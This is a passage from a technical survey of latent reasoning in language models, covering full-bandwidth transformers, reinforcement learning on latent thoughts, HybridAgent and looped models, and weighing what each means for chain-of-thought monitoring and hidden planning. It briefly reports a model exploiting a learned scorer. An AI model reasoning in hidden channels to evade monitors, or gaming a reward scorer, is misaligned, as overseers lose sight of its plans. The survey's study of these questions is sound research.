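A larger limitation is that Coconut, CODI and NF-CoT all learn from reasoning chains that a person or another model has already written. Their results show that a network can carry known reasoning in a more compact form, with some loss. They provide little evidence about whether a model would develop long hidden reasoning without examples to copy, though Coconut's failure without its curriculum suggests that this doesn't happen easily. This matters for monitoring because a model developing a secret plan would have no written version to learn from.

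### The full-bandwidth transformer

In August 2026, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, most of them at Microsoft, presented a design that avoids this dependence. Their model writes ordinary text and learns mainly from ordinary text, but a hidden state accompanies each token back to the first layer. At step *t* the input is

*W*ᴴ *h*ₜ₋₁ ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳ *e*ₜ),

where *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous position's top hidden state, *e*ₜ is the embedding of the token that the model has just sampled from it, and *W*ᴴ and *W*ᴳ are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number in *W*ᴳ *e*ₜ into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore acts as a set of volume controls on the hidden state. Wang and colleagues chose this form because they feared that a plain sum would let the model ignore the hidden state, although a smaller test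 found no sign of that problem.

The design gives the first layer access to the whole stack's processing of earlier words, which it lacked in the fishing-pole example. In artificial tests, a simple classifier recovered a stored fact from the first layer's input almost perfectly with feedback, but did no better than chance without it. Feedback slowed generation by only 2.3%, because the hidden state already exists and the extra work is two matrix multiplications per token.

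Training is harder, since each input now depends on the previous output. Wang and colleagues approximate the dependence with repeated passes over the whole text:

1. The first pass is normal and produces a hidden state at every position.
2. The second pass shifts those states one position to the right, combines them with the token embeddings and runs the network again at all positions in parallel.
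3. A third pass does the same with the states from the second.

Each pass has to predict the next token, and *k* passes teach the model to handle *k* − 1 steps of feedback. To save computation, Wang and colleagues used a single pass for the first 75% of the training tokens. A model trained with only two passes after that became unstable when feedback continued for longer. Using three passes for 3% of the tokens kept it stable for 1,000 rounds. That recipe worked with 200 billion training tokens but failed with 400 billion, where the model needed three passes throughout the last quarter of training or a fourth pass at the end. Wang and colleagues don't know why so few passes are enough.

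The table gives scores for models with a billion parameters after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. The full-bandwidth model was trained on 400 billion tokens, which took about as much compute as training an ordinary model on 600 billion. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, while HumanEval and MBPP test coding, with three attempts allowed.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Ordinary, 1,000B tokens |
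|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

The two middle columns use the same weights, so the one-to-four-point difference between them comes from the hidden channel. The gain over the ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens partly reflects 50% more training computation, but Wang and colleagues didn't train an ordinary model on 600 billion tokens to measure how much.

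Feedback also shortened some of the written reasoning. Asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, a base model (one without instruction tuning) worked through a long division of more than 300 tokens. With feedback, the same model wrote 137/500 = 0.274 and gave the answer. The model's solutions to MATH-500 problems were often shorter too when the prompt contained no worked examples. With examples in the prompt, the typical solution shrank only from 486 tokens to 467. Accuracy on MATH-500 improved reliably only after instruction tuning, when the shortening had largely disappeared. Models without feedback had produced the worked solutions in the instruction data, and Wang and colleagues suspect that training on these solutions taught the new model to spell everything out again.

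Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder. A person can still read every token, but the tokens no longer carry all the information that returns to the first layer. A saved transcript also omits the hidden states, so anyone who wants to resume or study a conversation must reconstruct them.

The model's stored states were easy to reconstruct. On four MATH-500 solutions averaging 420 tokens, three parallel passes over the finished text recovered them almost exactly and gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. Three passes through a 24-layer network amount to 72 layers of serial computation, whereas step-by-step feedback over 420 tokens would allow about 10,000. So in these solutions, the hidden channel did very little computation that depended on a long chain of steps. This result comes from one small model trained on only a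 few passes, and more feedback training might produce longer chains.

Several other groups published related designs in 2026. Some feed back a hidden state from a middle layer instead of the last one. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) adds a comparable gate to a looped model, balancing the current token's embedding against the previous token's hidden state from the preceding loop. Wang and colleagues see no reason to expect one version to beat the others. None of these groups has trained a model on more text than Wang and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues suggest that a full-bandwidth model might keep its shorter reasoning if its later training used solutions it had written itself with feedback turned on, but they have not tried this.

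## Experiments with reinforcement learning over latent states

Coconut, CODI and NF-CoT train models to compress reasoning that someone has already written. Models that reason in text learned to do more than imitate written solutions through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires a way to check the answer but no worked solution. If it also worked on hidden states, a model could develop hidden reasoning it had never seen in writing.

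### The missing term

Suppose a model answers a question *x* by sampling the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The standard policy-gradient method changes the model's weights in the direction

∇*J* ≈ *A* · Σₜ ∇ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *J* is the average reward and the advantage *A* measures how much better this attempt did than others. Most of the experiments use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right and earn a reward of 1, their advantage is about 1.7 and that of the other six is about −0.6. Every token in the two right attempts then becomes more likely, and every token in the others less likely.

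Now replace the written steps with continuous thoughts *h*₁ to *h*ₘ, followed by answer tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. The formula would become

∇*J* ≈ *A* · [ Σₖ ∇ log *p*(*h*ₖ | *x*, *h*₁ … *h*ₖ₋₁) + Σₛ ∇ log *p*(*a*ₛ | *x*, *h*₁ … *h*ₘ, *a*₁ … *a*ₛ₋₁) ].

A Coconut-style model computes each thought deterministically instead of sampling it from a distribution, so thoughts have no probabilities to raise or lower and the first sum is empty. GRPO also limits each update using the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, but a thought has no such ratio. Finally, all eight attempts contain the same thoughts, so comparing them cannot show whether a different thought would have worked better.

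The second sum can still train the latent thoughts, because the answer's probability depends on them and they depend on the weights. The gradient has to pass back through every latent step, as it does in Coconut's training. This provides feedback on the latent thoughts the model produced but no way to explore alternatives.

Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) compared reinforcement learning on written and latent reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*. They trained one version of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write out its steps and another to use six latent steps, then ran GRPO on both with the same 10,000 maths problems. On MATH-500, the score of the model that wrote out its steps rose from 22.0% to 38.7%, while the latent model's rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. On GSM8K, the latent model's chance of at least one right answer in four attempts fell from 29.9%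 to 24.1%.

GRPO usually helps partly by making models write more. In this experiment, the GSM8K answers of the model that wrote out its reasoning grew from 105 tokens to 216. The latent model had a fixed number of steps. Giving it more did not help, and at 64 steps its accuracy dropped sharply. It also started with far fewer correct attempts for GRPO to reinforce, which put it at a disadvantage.

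The researchers then trained a small scorer to predict, from each latent step, whether the final answer would be right, and adjusted the model to raise the predicted score. Training was unstable. When they froze the scorer, the predicted scores rose steadily but accuracy did not, partly because the model had learned to exploit the scorer.

### Making each thought a random draw

One repair is to give every thought a probability, as NF-CoT does by design. You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, added one to existing Coconut and CODI models. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, so the same question produces slightly different thoughts each time. At each step they run the network several times with different parts switched off, take the mean μ and variance σ² of the results, and score the thought *h* that the model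 actually used as if it came from a normal distribution:

log *p*(*h*) = −(*d*/2) log(2πσ²) − ‖*h* − μ‖² / (2σ²),

where *d* is the number of dimensions. After a good attempt, training moves μ towards *h*, and after a bad one it moves μ away. The normal distribution is only a stand-in, since nothing guarantees that dropout produces one. You and colleagues also trained the model to decide when to stop thinking, up to a maximum of 12 thoughts, and included that decision in the reward calculation.

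Reinforcement learning barely changed accuracy on a single attempt. With CODI on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 42.8% for GPT-2 and from 55.2% to 55.3% for Llama 3.2 1B. The gains were larger when the model could try repeatedly, with dropout switched on to vary its attempts. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, the chance that Llama with Coconut got at least one of eight attempts right rose from 45.0% to 57.1%. You and colleagues also report a lead of 1.2 points over written reasoning on GSM8K. That implies written reasoning scored about 54%, but Shen and colleagues measured 61.6% with the same Llama model when they introduced CODI.

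According to *Latent-GRPO* (2026), applying GRPO directly to random latent thoughts is unstable. Noise can push a vector into a region that the model never learned to interpret, and learning from several different correct paths at once can do harm. The proposed fixes include masking the advantage of invalid samples and restricting the noise to one side. A good thought can precede a wrong answer, so *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) holds each thought fixed, samples several answers from it and credits the thought with their average reward. *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) applies the same kind of formula while the model is answering a question. It samples candidates around the current thought vectors and moves the vectors themselves towards the candidates that earn more reward.

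### Rewarding only the text

Other researchers assign no probability to the latent thoughts and apply reinforcement learning only to the tokens around them. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, still sample a token at every reasoning step, so every step has a probability and a token that a reader can see. The next input blends that token's embedding with a mixture like the one in soft thinking. A learned gate sets the blend, which is almost entirely the token's embedding at the start of training. The method needs no written solutions to copy. On five question-answering datasets, it averaged 38.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 36.7% for ordinary GRPO.

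*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Switch, a model that alternates between text and latent steps. It samples one marker token to enter latent mode and another to leave it, and GRPO applies to the markers and the text. In latent mode, each hidden state becomes the next input, and the gradient flows back through these steps. *LanteRn* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, likewise treats latent steps as intermediate computation and assigns them no probability.

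Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to place the markers around stretches of written reasoning where the original model had been unsure of the next token. They then used a curriculum to replace the text inside the markers with latent steps, up to 16 per stretch. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.7% to 79.3%. A model trained to write out all its reasoning scored 80.6%, but it had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison favours Switch.

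Switch also did most of its reasoning in text. It wrote an average of 1,721 tokens per problem on MATH-500, up from 1,433 before reinforcement learning, while the writing model used 2,079. Although the reward included a bonus for correct answers that used latent mode, Switch entered that mode on 58% of problems, down from 81%. The longer text may therefore explain much of the improvement.

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves after four continuous thoughts, then applied GRPO with rewards based on a chess engine. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% on 100 positions, compared with 52% for a model that had the same rewards but reasoned in words. The quality of the moves did not improve. On 1,000 positions, the trained latent model made legal moves 56.7% of the time, and 56.5% when Kshirsagar replaced its thoughts with one fixed vector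 that contained nothing about the board. Removing the thoughts entirely lowered the rate by two points. Reinforcement learning had improved the model's weights, and the content of the thoughts contributed almost nothing to the gain. Each result comes from a single training run, and Switch lost more accuracy in similar tests on maths, so the finding may not generalize.

### Hybrid Reasoning Agents

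Zou, Qi and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, Together AI and the University of Illinois, published the largest of these experiments, *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, in October 2026. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to think in vectors and to use a Python interpreter and a web search engine through text.

Their system, HybridAgent, enters latent mode by sampling a marker token. A small added network then turns each final hidden state *h* into the next input,

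*e* = *h* + *W*₂ σ(*W*₁ *h*),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The model returns to text when the token whose embedding lies closest to *e* is the exit marker. A latent stretch lasts between 16 and 256 steps. The stored summaries of earlier positions carry over from one tool call to the next, so the model keeps its earlier thoughts without translating them into words.

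For the supervised stage, Zou and colleagues converted 54,000 written solutions. Two OpenAI models decided which steps to hide, with preference for steps where the Qwen model was already confident, the opposite of Switch's choice. A further model checked that a reader could still follow the decisions from the visible text. Training then had three parts:

1. The model learned from the written solutions where the markers go.
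2. With the model frozen, the added network learned to turn each hidden state into the embedding of the next token in the hidden text.
3. The model ran once on the true text to produce its own latent inputs, then ran again on those inputs, and training adjusted both parts together.

The third part mattered because the model would otherwise never have seen its own imperfect vectors as input. It raised the 14B model's score on MATH-500 from 73.8% to 84.2%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training on text.

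The reinforcement stage used GRPO on 12,000 maths examples for one version of the model and 1,000 search examples for another. It rewarded correct answers and the use of both tools, and penalised bad formatting. Nothing rewarded latent mode, but the 14B model used it more as training went on. The software records the latent vectors during each attempt, then feeds them back in as constants for the update and recomputes only the probabilities of the text. This is fast because the model can process the whole attempt in parallel. However, it leaves out a part of the gradient that Switch keeps, which captures how a change in the weights would have changed the latent vectors. As a result, the update mainly teaches the model to use the vectors it had already produced.

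The 8B results, with two text-only reinforcement methods for comparison, were:

| Benchmark | Text, GRPO | Text, ARPO (designed for tool use) | HybridAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 39.4% | 41.5% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 82.0% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | 43.9% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| MuSiQue (questions with several linked lookups) | 27.5% | 28.5% | 32.0% |
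| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 32.0% | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| WebWalker (searching within websites) | 30.0% | 32.0% | 42.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.8% | 8.8% | 14.4% |

Across all 11 benchmarks and the three model sizes, Zou and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 10.4%. The leads in maths at 8B and 14B are smaller than the reported margin of error of about 3.8 points. The gains are much larger on web research, where a model most needs to fit its reasoning around tool calls.

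HybridAgent was also 1.8 to 2.6 times faster than matching text agents:

| Model | Reduction in total steps, text and latent | Estimated computing cost per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 35% | $359 → $98 |
| 8B | 52% | $439 → $121 |
| 14B | 54% | $470 → $176 |

A latent step needs a full forward pass, just as a token does, so the savings come mainly from shorter solutions. The 4B estimate of a 73% saving therefore looks too high, since cutting steps by 35% should save little more than a third. The estimates also leave out reading the prompt and running the tools.

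To let people read the latent steps, Zou and colleagues replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. The resulting text is mostly fluent but contains mistakes. In one example, it has "William's distance law" where the search results had Wien's displacement law. The text is readable because training pushed every vector towards the embedding of a real token.

The interventions on MATH-500 suggest that the readout captures most of what the vectors contribute. When Zou and colleagues replaced the vector with the closest token's embedding, accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 82.6% at 8B and from 88.2% to 87.2% at 14B. Random tokens cut it to 41.2% and 44.6%, respectively. HybridAgent's latent mode therefore works much like writing without showing the words, which makes it a weak test of whether a model can reason in a form that words can't capture.

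Zou and colleagues also gave monitors only the visible text and asked them to predict whether the final answer was right. Their predictions were about as accurate as those for text agents, or more accurate. The test covered mistakes in maths, where there is no incentive to hide anything, so it doesn't show that the visible text would reveal deliberate deception.

### Looped models

Looped models avoid the problem of the missing term because they still sample every token, however many times they apply their layers first. Ordinary GRPO therefore works on them, but the results have been modest. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, which made only limited gains from reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) attributes this partly to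 the fast software for generating attempts, which assumes a fixed depth, while Ouro can vary its depth.

Another possible cause is that the reward reaches only the last loop directly. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) introduces RLTT, which calculates the sampled token's probability after every loop and spreads the reward over all the loops. It beat GRPO on hard maths benchmarks under matched conditions, though the number of loops was fixed. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), RLTT took a 1.4-billion-parameter looped model from 35.3% to 47.3% on GSM8K in 140 updates. That model had only been pretrained, and almost any practice on the task helps at that stage, so the gain is weak evidence that rewarding every loop helps.

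RLTT needs extra memory for the probabilities from each loop. *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an alternative that uses the output of later loops to train earlier ones directly, so it doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

### Length and difficulty

Written reasoning has gained most from reinforcement learning on hard problems that take thousands of tokens of trial and error. QwQ-32B's solutions in the soft-thinking tests, for example, averaged about 6,500 tokens. The latent stretches in these experiments were far shorter:

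| Study | Largest model | Most latent steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Kshirsagar | 14B | 4 |
| Özeren and Assenmacher | 1.5B | 6 in training, 64 in one test |
| You and colleagues (Coconut and CODI models) | 1B | 12 |
| Yang and colleagues | 8B | 16 in training |
| Zou and colleagues | 14B | 256 |

HybridAgent's solutions were short, with the 14B version averaging 284 visible tokens and 183 latent steps on MATH-500 and AIME problems. Zou and colleagues capped the combined number of text and latent steps at 4,096 for maths and 24,000 for the harder research tasks. The text agents had the same caps, which may have prevented the long solutions that reinforcement learning normally encourages. The 14B HybridAgent scored 45.8% on the 2026 AIME, whereas QwQ-32B, a larger model without such a tight limit, had scored 76.9% on the 2024 contest with ordinary sampling.

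## Experiments with looped transformers

A looped transformer learns to predict the next token in ordinary text, as other language models do, and does not need worked solutions to compress. Researchers have therefore trained looped models on far more data than they have used for continuous-thought models. The full-bandwidth transformer was trained on 400 billion tokens. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model that the Chinese recruitment platform Boss Zhipin released in July 2026, was trained on 28 trillion.

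### One token through Huginn

Huginn, the model that Geiping and colleagues presented in 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. It predicts a token in three stages:

1. Two initial layers turn the prompt into vectors *e*, one for each token.
2. A block of four layers runs *r* times. It starts from a state *s*₀ made of random numbers and computes *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), so every loop receives both the previous loop's output and the processed prompt.
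3. Two final layers turn the last state, *s*ᵣ, into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 loops, the token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

Geiping and colleagues explain the repeated input by comparing the loop to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, each of which needs both the current guess and the data that define the problem. If *e* entered only at the start, later loops would have no direct access to the question. The random starting state encourages the model to reach the same result from any starting point.

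The researchers trained Huginn on 795 billion tokens, weighted towards code and mathematics. For each small batch, they drew a new loop count at random. The average was 32, with most draws below that and a few far above it. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight loops. Because Huginn was trained with many loop counts, users can choose the count when they run it.

### Which tasks gained from more loops

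| Benchmark | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 84.8% | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 57.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 23.3% | 24.9% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) | 36.1% | 45.1% | 48.7% | 65.2% |

The SciQ score had nearly levelled off by eight loops, and the ARC-Easy score rose only four points after that. In Geiping and colleagues' own results, the HellaSwag score rose another 20 points between eight and 32 loops, although they describe it as close to its peak at eight. They also tested Huginn at up to 64 loops.

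Scores on GSM8K and HumanEval kept improving well beyond eight loops. Huginn solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and 34.8% with 32, or 42.1% under more lenient rules for extracting the answer from its output. A version made by averaging weights from the end of training reached 38.6% at 64 loops, or 47.2% under the lenient rules, though some of that gain came from the averaging. On the harder ARC questions, accuracy levelled off at 8 to 12 loops when the prompt held no worked examples and at about 32 when it held 25 or more.

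Geiping and colleagues trained an otherwise identical version of Huginn that ran the block only once. After 180 billion training tokens each, this version scored 1.8% on GSM8K and Huginn scored 9.0%. But training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, so the gap reflects both looping and much more computation.

In another experiment, each token started from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers, which cut the number of loops needed by one or two. Starting this way matters because it removes the limit that loops normally place on the depth of hidden reasoning.

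### Ouro, Nanbeige4.2-3B and the cost of a loop

Huginn repeats a small block many times. The two larger efforts that followed repeat a whole stack of layers a few times:

| | Huginn | Ouro-2.6B | Nanbeige4.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 2.6 billion | 4 billion, 3 billion of them outside the embeddings |
| Layers that repeat | 4 of 8 | All 48 | All 22 |
| Loops | 32 on average in training | 4 | 2 |
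| Layers applied per token | 132 at 32 loops | 192 | 44 |
| Training text | 795 billion tokens | 7.7 trillion | 28 trillion |

Looping a transformer's layers reduces the number of weights but not the computation. Raschka explains that in Nanbeige, the hidden state still passes through 44 layers, and in training the error signal has to pass back through all of them.

Looping does not save attention memory either. Each layer computes its stored summaries of earlier tokens, called the attention cache, from the hidden states it receives. On the second loop, layer 1 uses the same weights on a different hidden state, so it produces a different summary. Nanbeige therefore needs 44 summaries per token. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second loop effectively doubled peak attention memory. Reading the prompt in chunks let an Apple computer with 32 gigabytes of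 memory handle prompts 2.7 times as long.

Sharing one cache between loops has had mixed results. The developers' report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), found that sharing halved the memory but gave consistently smaller gains. Ouro's developers, Zhu and colleagues, found a compromise that saves memory. When they kept only the last loop's summaries while the model was writing, GSM8K accuracy barely changed, rounding to 78.9% both before and after. Keeping only the first loop's summaries cut it to 18.7%. The model still needed all four sets while reading the prompt.

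Ouro-2.6B matched or beat the base version of Qwen3-8B on several reasoning benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, where it scored 80.5% against 77.7%. But running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic per token as running a 10-billion-parameter model once, so the result shows a saving in parameters rather than computation.

Looped models can still write a chain of thought, because they sample each token and read it back. Huginn's GSM8K scores come from prompts that include worked solutions to imitate. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro on 8.3 million examples, mostly math and code, to make "Thinking" versions that reason at length in text. Nanbeige has modes with and without written reasoning, and its developers used reinforcement learning to keep the written reasoning from running too long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly loops, also writes out reasoning.

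### Why training breaks down

Geiping and colleagues needed three attempts to train Huginn. In the first, every loop mixed the tokens together a little more, until the model had the same hidden state for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted no better than one. The third run worked after they added extra normalisation, which controls the size of the numbers, and lowered the learning rate. All of their normalisation schemes had worked in small trial models.

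Zhu and colleagues first trained Ouro with eight loops, but the training error spiked and the gradients oscillated, so they cut the count to four. The Nanbeige team also found that using more than two passes made training less stable and brought little benefit.

Training looped transformers can be unstable partly because the same weights push the hidden state in the same direction on each loop. If *N* different layers add updates of size *u* in unrelated directions, the total grows to about √*N* · *u*. If *N* loops add aligned updates, it grows to *N* · *u*, which for eight loops is 8*u* instead of about 2.8*u*. *Loop-μP* (2026) therefore proposes multiplying every update by 1/*N*. With this rule, training stayed stable at up to eight loops and 384 applied layers, and the same learning rate worked for every loop count.

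*Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs with 12 layers and 318 million parameters. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, and each model used the same number of loops in training and testing.

| Loops | Plain looping | Original input added at every loop | Fu and colleagues' redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.7% | 43.2% | 41.5% |
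| 6 | 37.3% | 42.0% | 42.9% |
| 9 | 24.9% | 42.7% | 43.4% |

The plain model got worse at six loops and collapsed at nine. The redesign gives every layer the previous loop's output but uses it only to select which information attention retrieves, so the output can't directly make the state grow. This model trained stably with up to 12 loops, but scored worse with 12 than with nine. Its best result is only 0.2 points above that of the simpler model that adds the input again at each loop, which reached its score with three loops. The redesign solved the stability problem in these tests, but the extra loops showed little benefit.

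*Closing the Loop* describes runs in which the component that decides when to stop looping learned to stop after the first loop. The later loops then received no training, and the model behaved as an ordinary transformer, but its prediction error gave no sign of the change. In an eight-loop run that avoided this failure, loops five to eight still barely changed the error.

### Running more loops than in training

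If a looped model could simply run longer on harder problems, its operator could deepen its hidden reasoning at will. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running Ouro-2.6B, trained with four loops, at every count from one to eight:

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base model | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| AIME 2025, Thinking model | 2.0% | 40.7% | 50.7% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 46.0% | 38.0% | 24.3% |

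Neither score improved beyond four loops. The MMLU score fell by two points, while the AIME score halved. AIME may have suffered more because its problems take long written solutions, in which slightly worse predictions have many chances to cause a mistake. An MMLU question needs only one choice. Fu and colleagues likewise found that each of their models did best at the loop count it was trained with. The model trained with nine loops did much worse at 12.

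Varying the number of loops during training helps. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, Kolokolov (2026) trained models of 46 to 110 million parameters with a fixed two loops, with one to six at random, or with two to four at random. The two-to-four schedule worked best. When those models ran at twice their trained depth, the prediction error rose by only 0.038 nats, so they gave the correct next token about 4% less probability on average. The minimum number of loops mattered more than the maximum, presumably because a model that must also work with one loop learns to rely less on the others.

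With a fixed number of loops, the direction of the hidden state stabilized as looping continued, but the predictions got worse. A stable hidden state therefore doesn't prove that the model has finished its reasoning correctly. One of several halting rules stops the loop when the state stops changing, so it relies on stability coinciding with correctly finished reasoning.

### Adding loops to a finished model

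Repeating the layers of an ordinary model without further training seriously damages its performance. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that running four middle layers of Qwen3-0.6B four times raised its perplexity from about 13 to 1,054. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, got better results by continuing to train. They kept four early layers, a block of eight to repeat and four final layers from the 22-layer TinyLlama, and discarded the other six. They first trained the new model on 26 billion tokens of general web text, a stage they call "healing", and then on 26 billion tokens that included mathematics. The model ran the repeated block four times on average during training.

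At 32 loops, the converted model scored 51.2% on GSM8K, compared with 45.2% for the original TinyLlama after the same training. The two scored about the same on MMLU, at 44.8% and 44.4%. Without the healing stage, the converted model kept its maths gain but fell to 39.4% on MMLU. The model handled eight times the average number of loops used in training, again after training with random loop counts. However, it needed 264 layer applications per token instead of 22.

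The Nanbeige developers, by contrast, found that a model trained with loops from the start did significantly better than a converted one. The amount of training may explain the disagreement. In a separate comparison over 120 billion tokens, McLeish and colleagues found that starting from the layers of a finished Llama model was far better than starting from random weights. They estimated that the random start would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. A developer training on trillions of tokens could pass that point.

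Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, taught a converted model something close to the box puzzle. Given rules such as "Ben passes to Max. Max passes to Eve", the model must say where a chain of passes ends. Shapiro split the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B into six initial layers, a looped block of 12, and six final layers. During training, Shapiro checked the state after each loop against the correct intermediate name, so that one loop learned to do one pass. The model kept working this way when Shapiro later graded only the final answers.

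The looped model stayed at 70% accuracy or better up to 18 passes, about 1.5 times the depth it was trained on. Overall it scored 84%, while a model of the same size that wrote out the steps scored 72%. Beyond ten passes, the looped model scored 53% and the other model 2.5%, and the looped model answered 7.6 times as fast. The puzzles are artificial and supply a correct answer for every intermediate step, which ordinary problems don't. The model could learn to follow the rules backwards as a separate task, but every method Shapiro tried for adding this ability harmed either the forward skill or the model's general competence.

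### More steps, but not more facts

Looping might improve a model by letting it store more knowledge in the same weights or by letting it do more with what it has stored. Zhu and colleagues tested these possibilities separately with artificial data. In the first experiment, small models memorised biographies of up to 500,000 invented people, each with five attributes such as birth date and employer. Models stored about two bits per parameter whether they had one loop or four.

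The second experiment needed few facts but many steps. The models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 and give the answer immediately. The table shows accuracy on the longest expressions at each level of difficulty.

| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
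| 12 different layers, run once | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

The last two models do the same amount of computation, but the looped one has a quarter of the layers to train. It likely does better because the arithmetic rules are the same at every level of the expression. The looped model can learn them once, while the 12-layer model has to learn them again at each depth. All the models had the same training budget, so the 12-layer model might have caught up with more training.

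Experiments on ordinary language support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Saunshi and colleagues ran four-layer blocks up to 12 times and found that extra loops improved performance on basic reasoning tasks 1.19 times as much as extra layers did. For next-token prediction on general text, Kolokolov found that looping gave only about a third of the benefit of adding layers. Predicting general text takes knowledge as well as reasoning, which may be why looping did worse there.

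Geiping and colleagues argue that Huginn also knows less but reasons well with the information it is given. When they supplied the relevant fact before each OpenBookQA question, Huginn's score rose from 38.2% to 49.2%. But ordinary models gained as much from the same help, with Pythia-12B rising 12.6 points and one version of OLMo-7B rising 11.6, so the controlled experiments with Ouro are better evidence.

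### Small puzzle solvers

Two tiny networks drew wide attention to looping in 2025, although neither is a language model. Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the first in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), known as HRM. It has 27 million parameters and learns from about a thousand examples to fill in a whole grid, such as a Sudoku. One module updates a detailed state several times, then another updates a high-level state, and the cycle repeats. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from *Less is More* (2025), replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network. In the notation of *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the updates are

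*z*ᴸ ← *f*(*z*ᴸ, *z*ᴴ + *x*), several times, and then *z*ᴴ ← *f*(*z*ᴴ, *z*ᴸ),

where *x* is the embedded puzzle, *z*ᴸ is the working state and *z*ᴴ holds the current answer. A version of TRM without attention solved 87.4% of extremely hard Sudokus. The version with attention, which has 7 million parameters, solved 85.3% of large mazes.

Both networks were also tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of how a coloured grid changes and must work out the result for a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% and TRM 44.6%. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes a retest on puzzles that the organisation keeps secret. HRM scored 32% on these, according to samot-gc's summary, *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. In the retest, HRM's two-level structure made little difference compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size, and most of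 the performance came from an outer loop that repeatedly refined the answer.

The ARC scores also depend on unusual training. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *BDH-CQ* that HRM and TRM learn from the example grids of the same puzzles they are tested on. The looped solver in *BDH-CQ* has 150 million parameters, receives those examples only when it has to answer, and scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. HRM and TRM show that a few million weights, applied repeatedly, can carry out a long search without writing anything down. However, they do this for one narrow kind of puzzle at a time and have no language in which to write their steps.

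## Experiments with a variable number of steps per token

Most looped models run the same number of loops for every token, so they use as much computation on a comma as on the result of a multiplication. A model that stopped early on easy tokens could save computation and use the most loops only on hard ones. Researchers have tried to train networks to do this since before the first transformers.

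### Adaptive computation time

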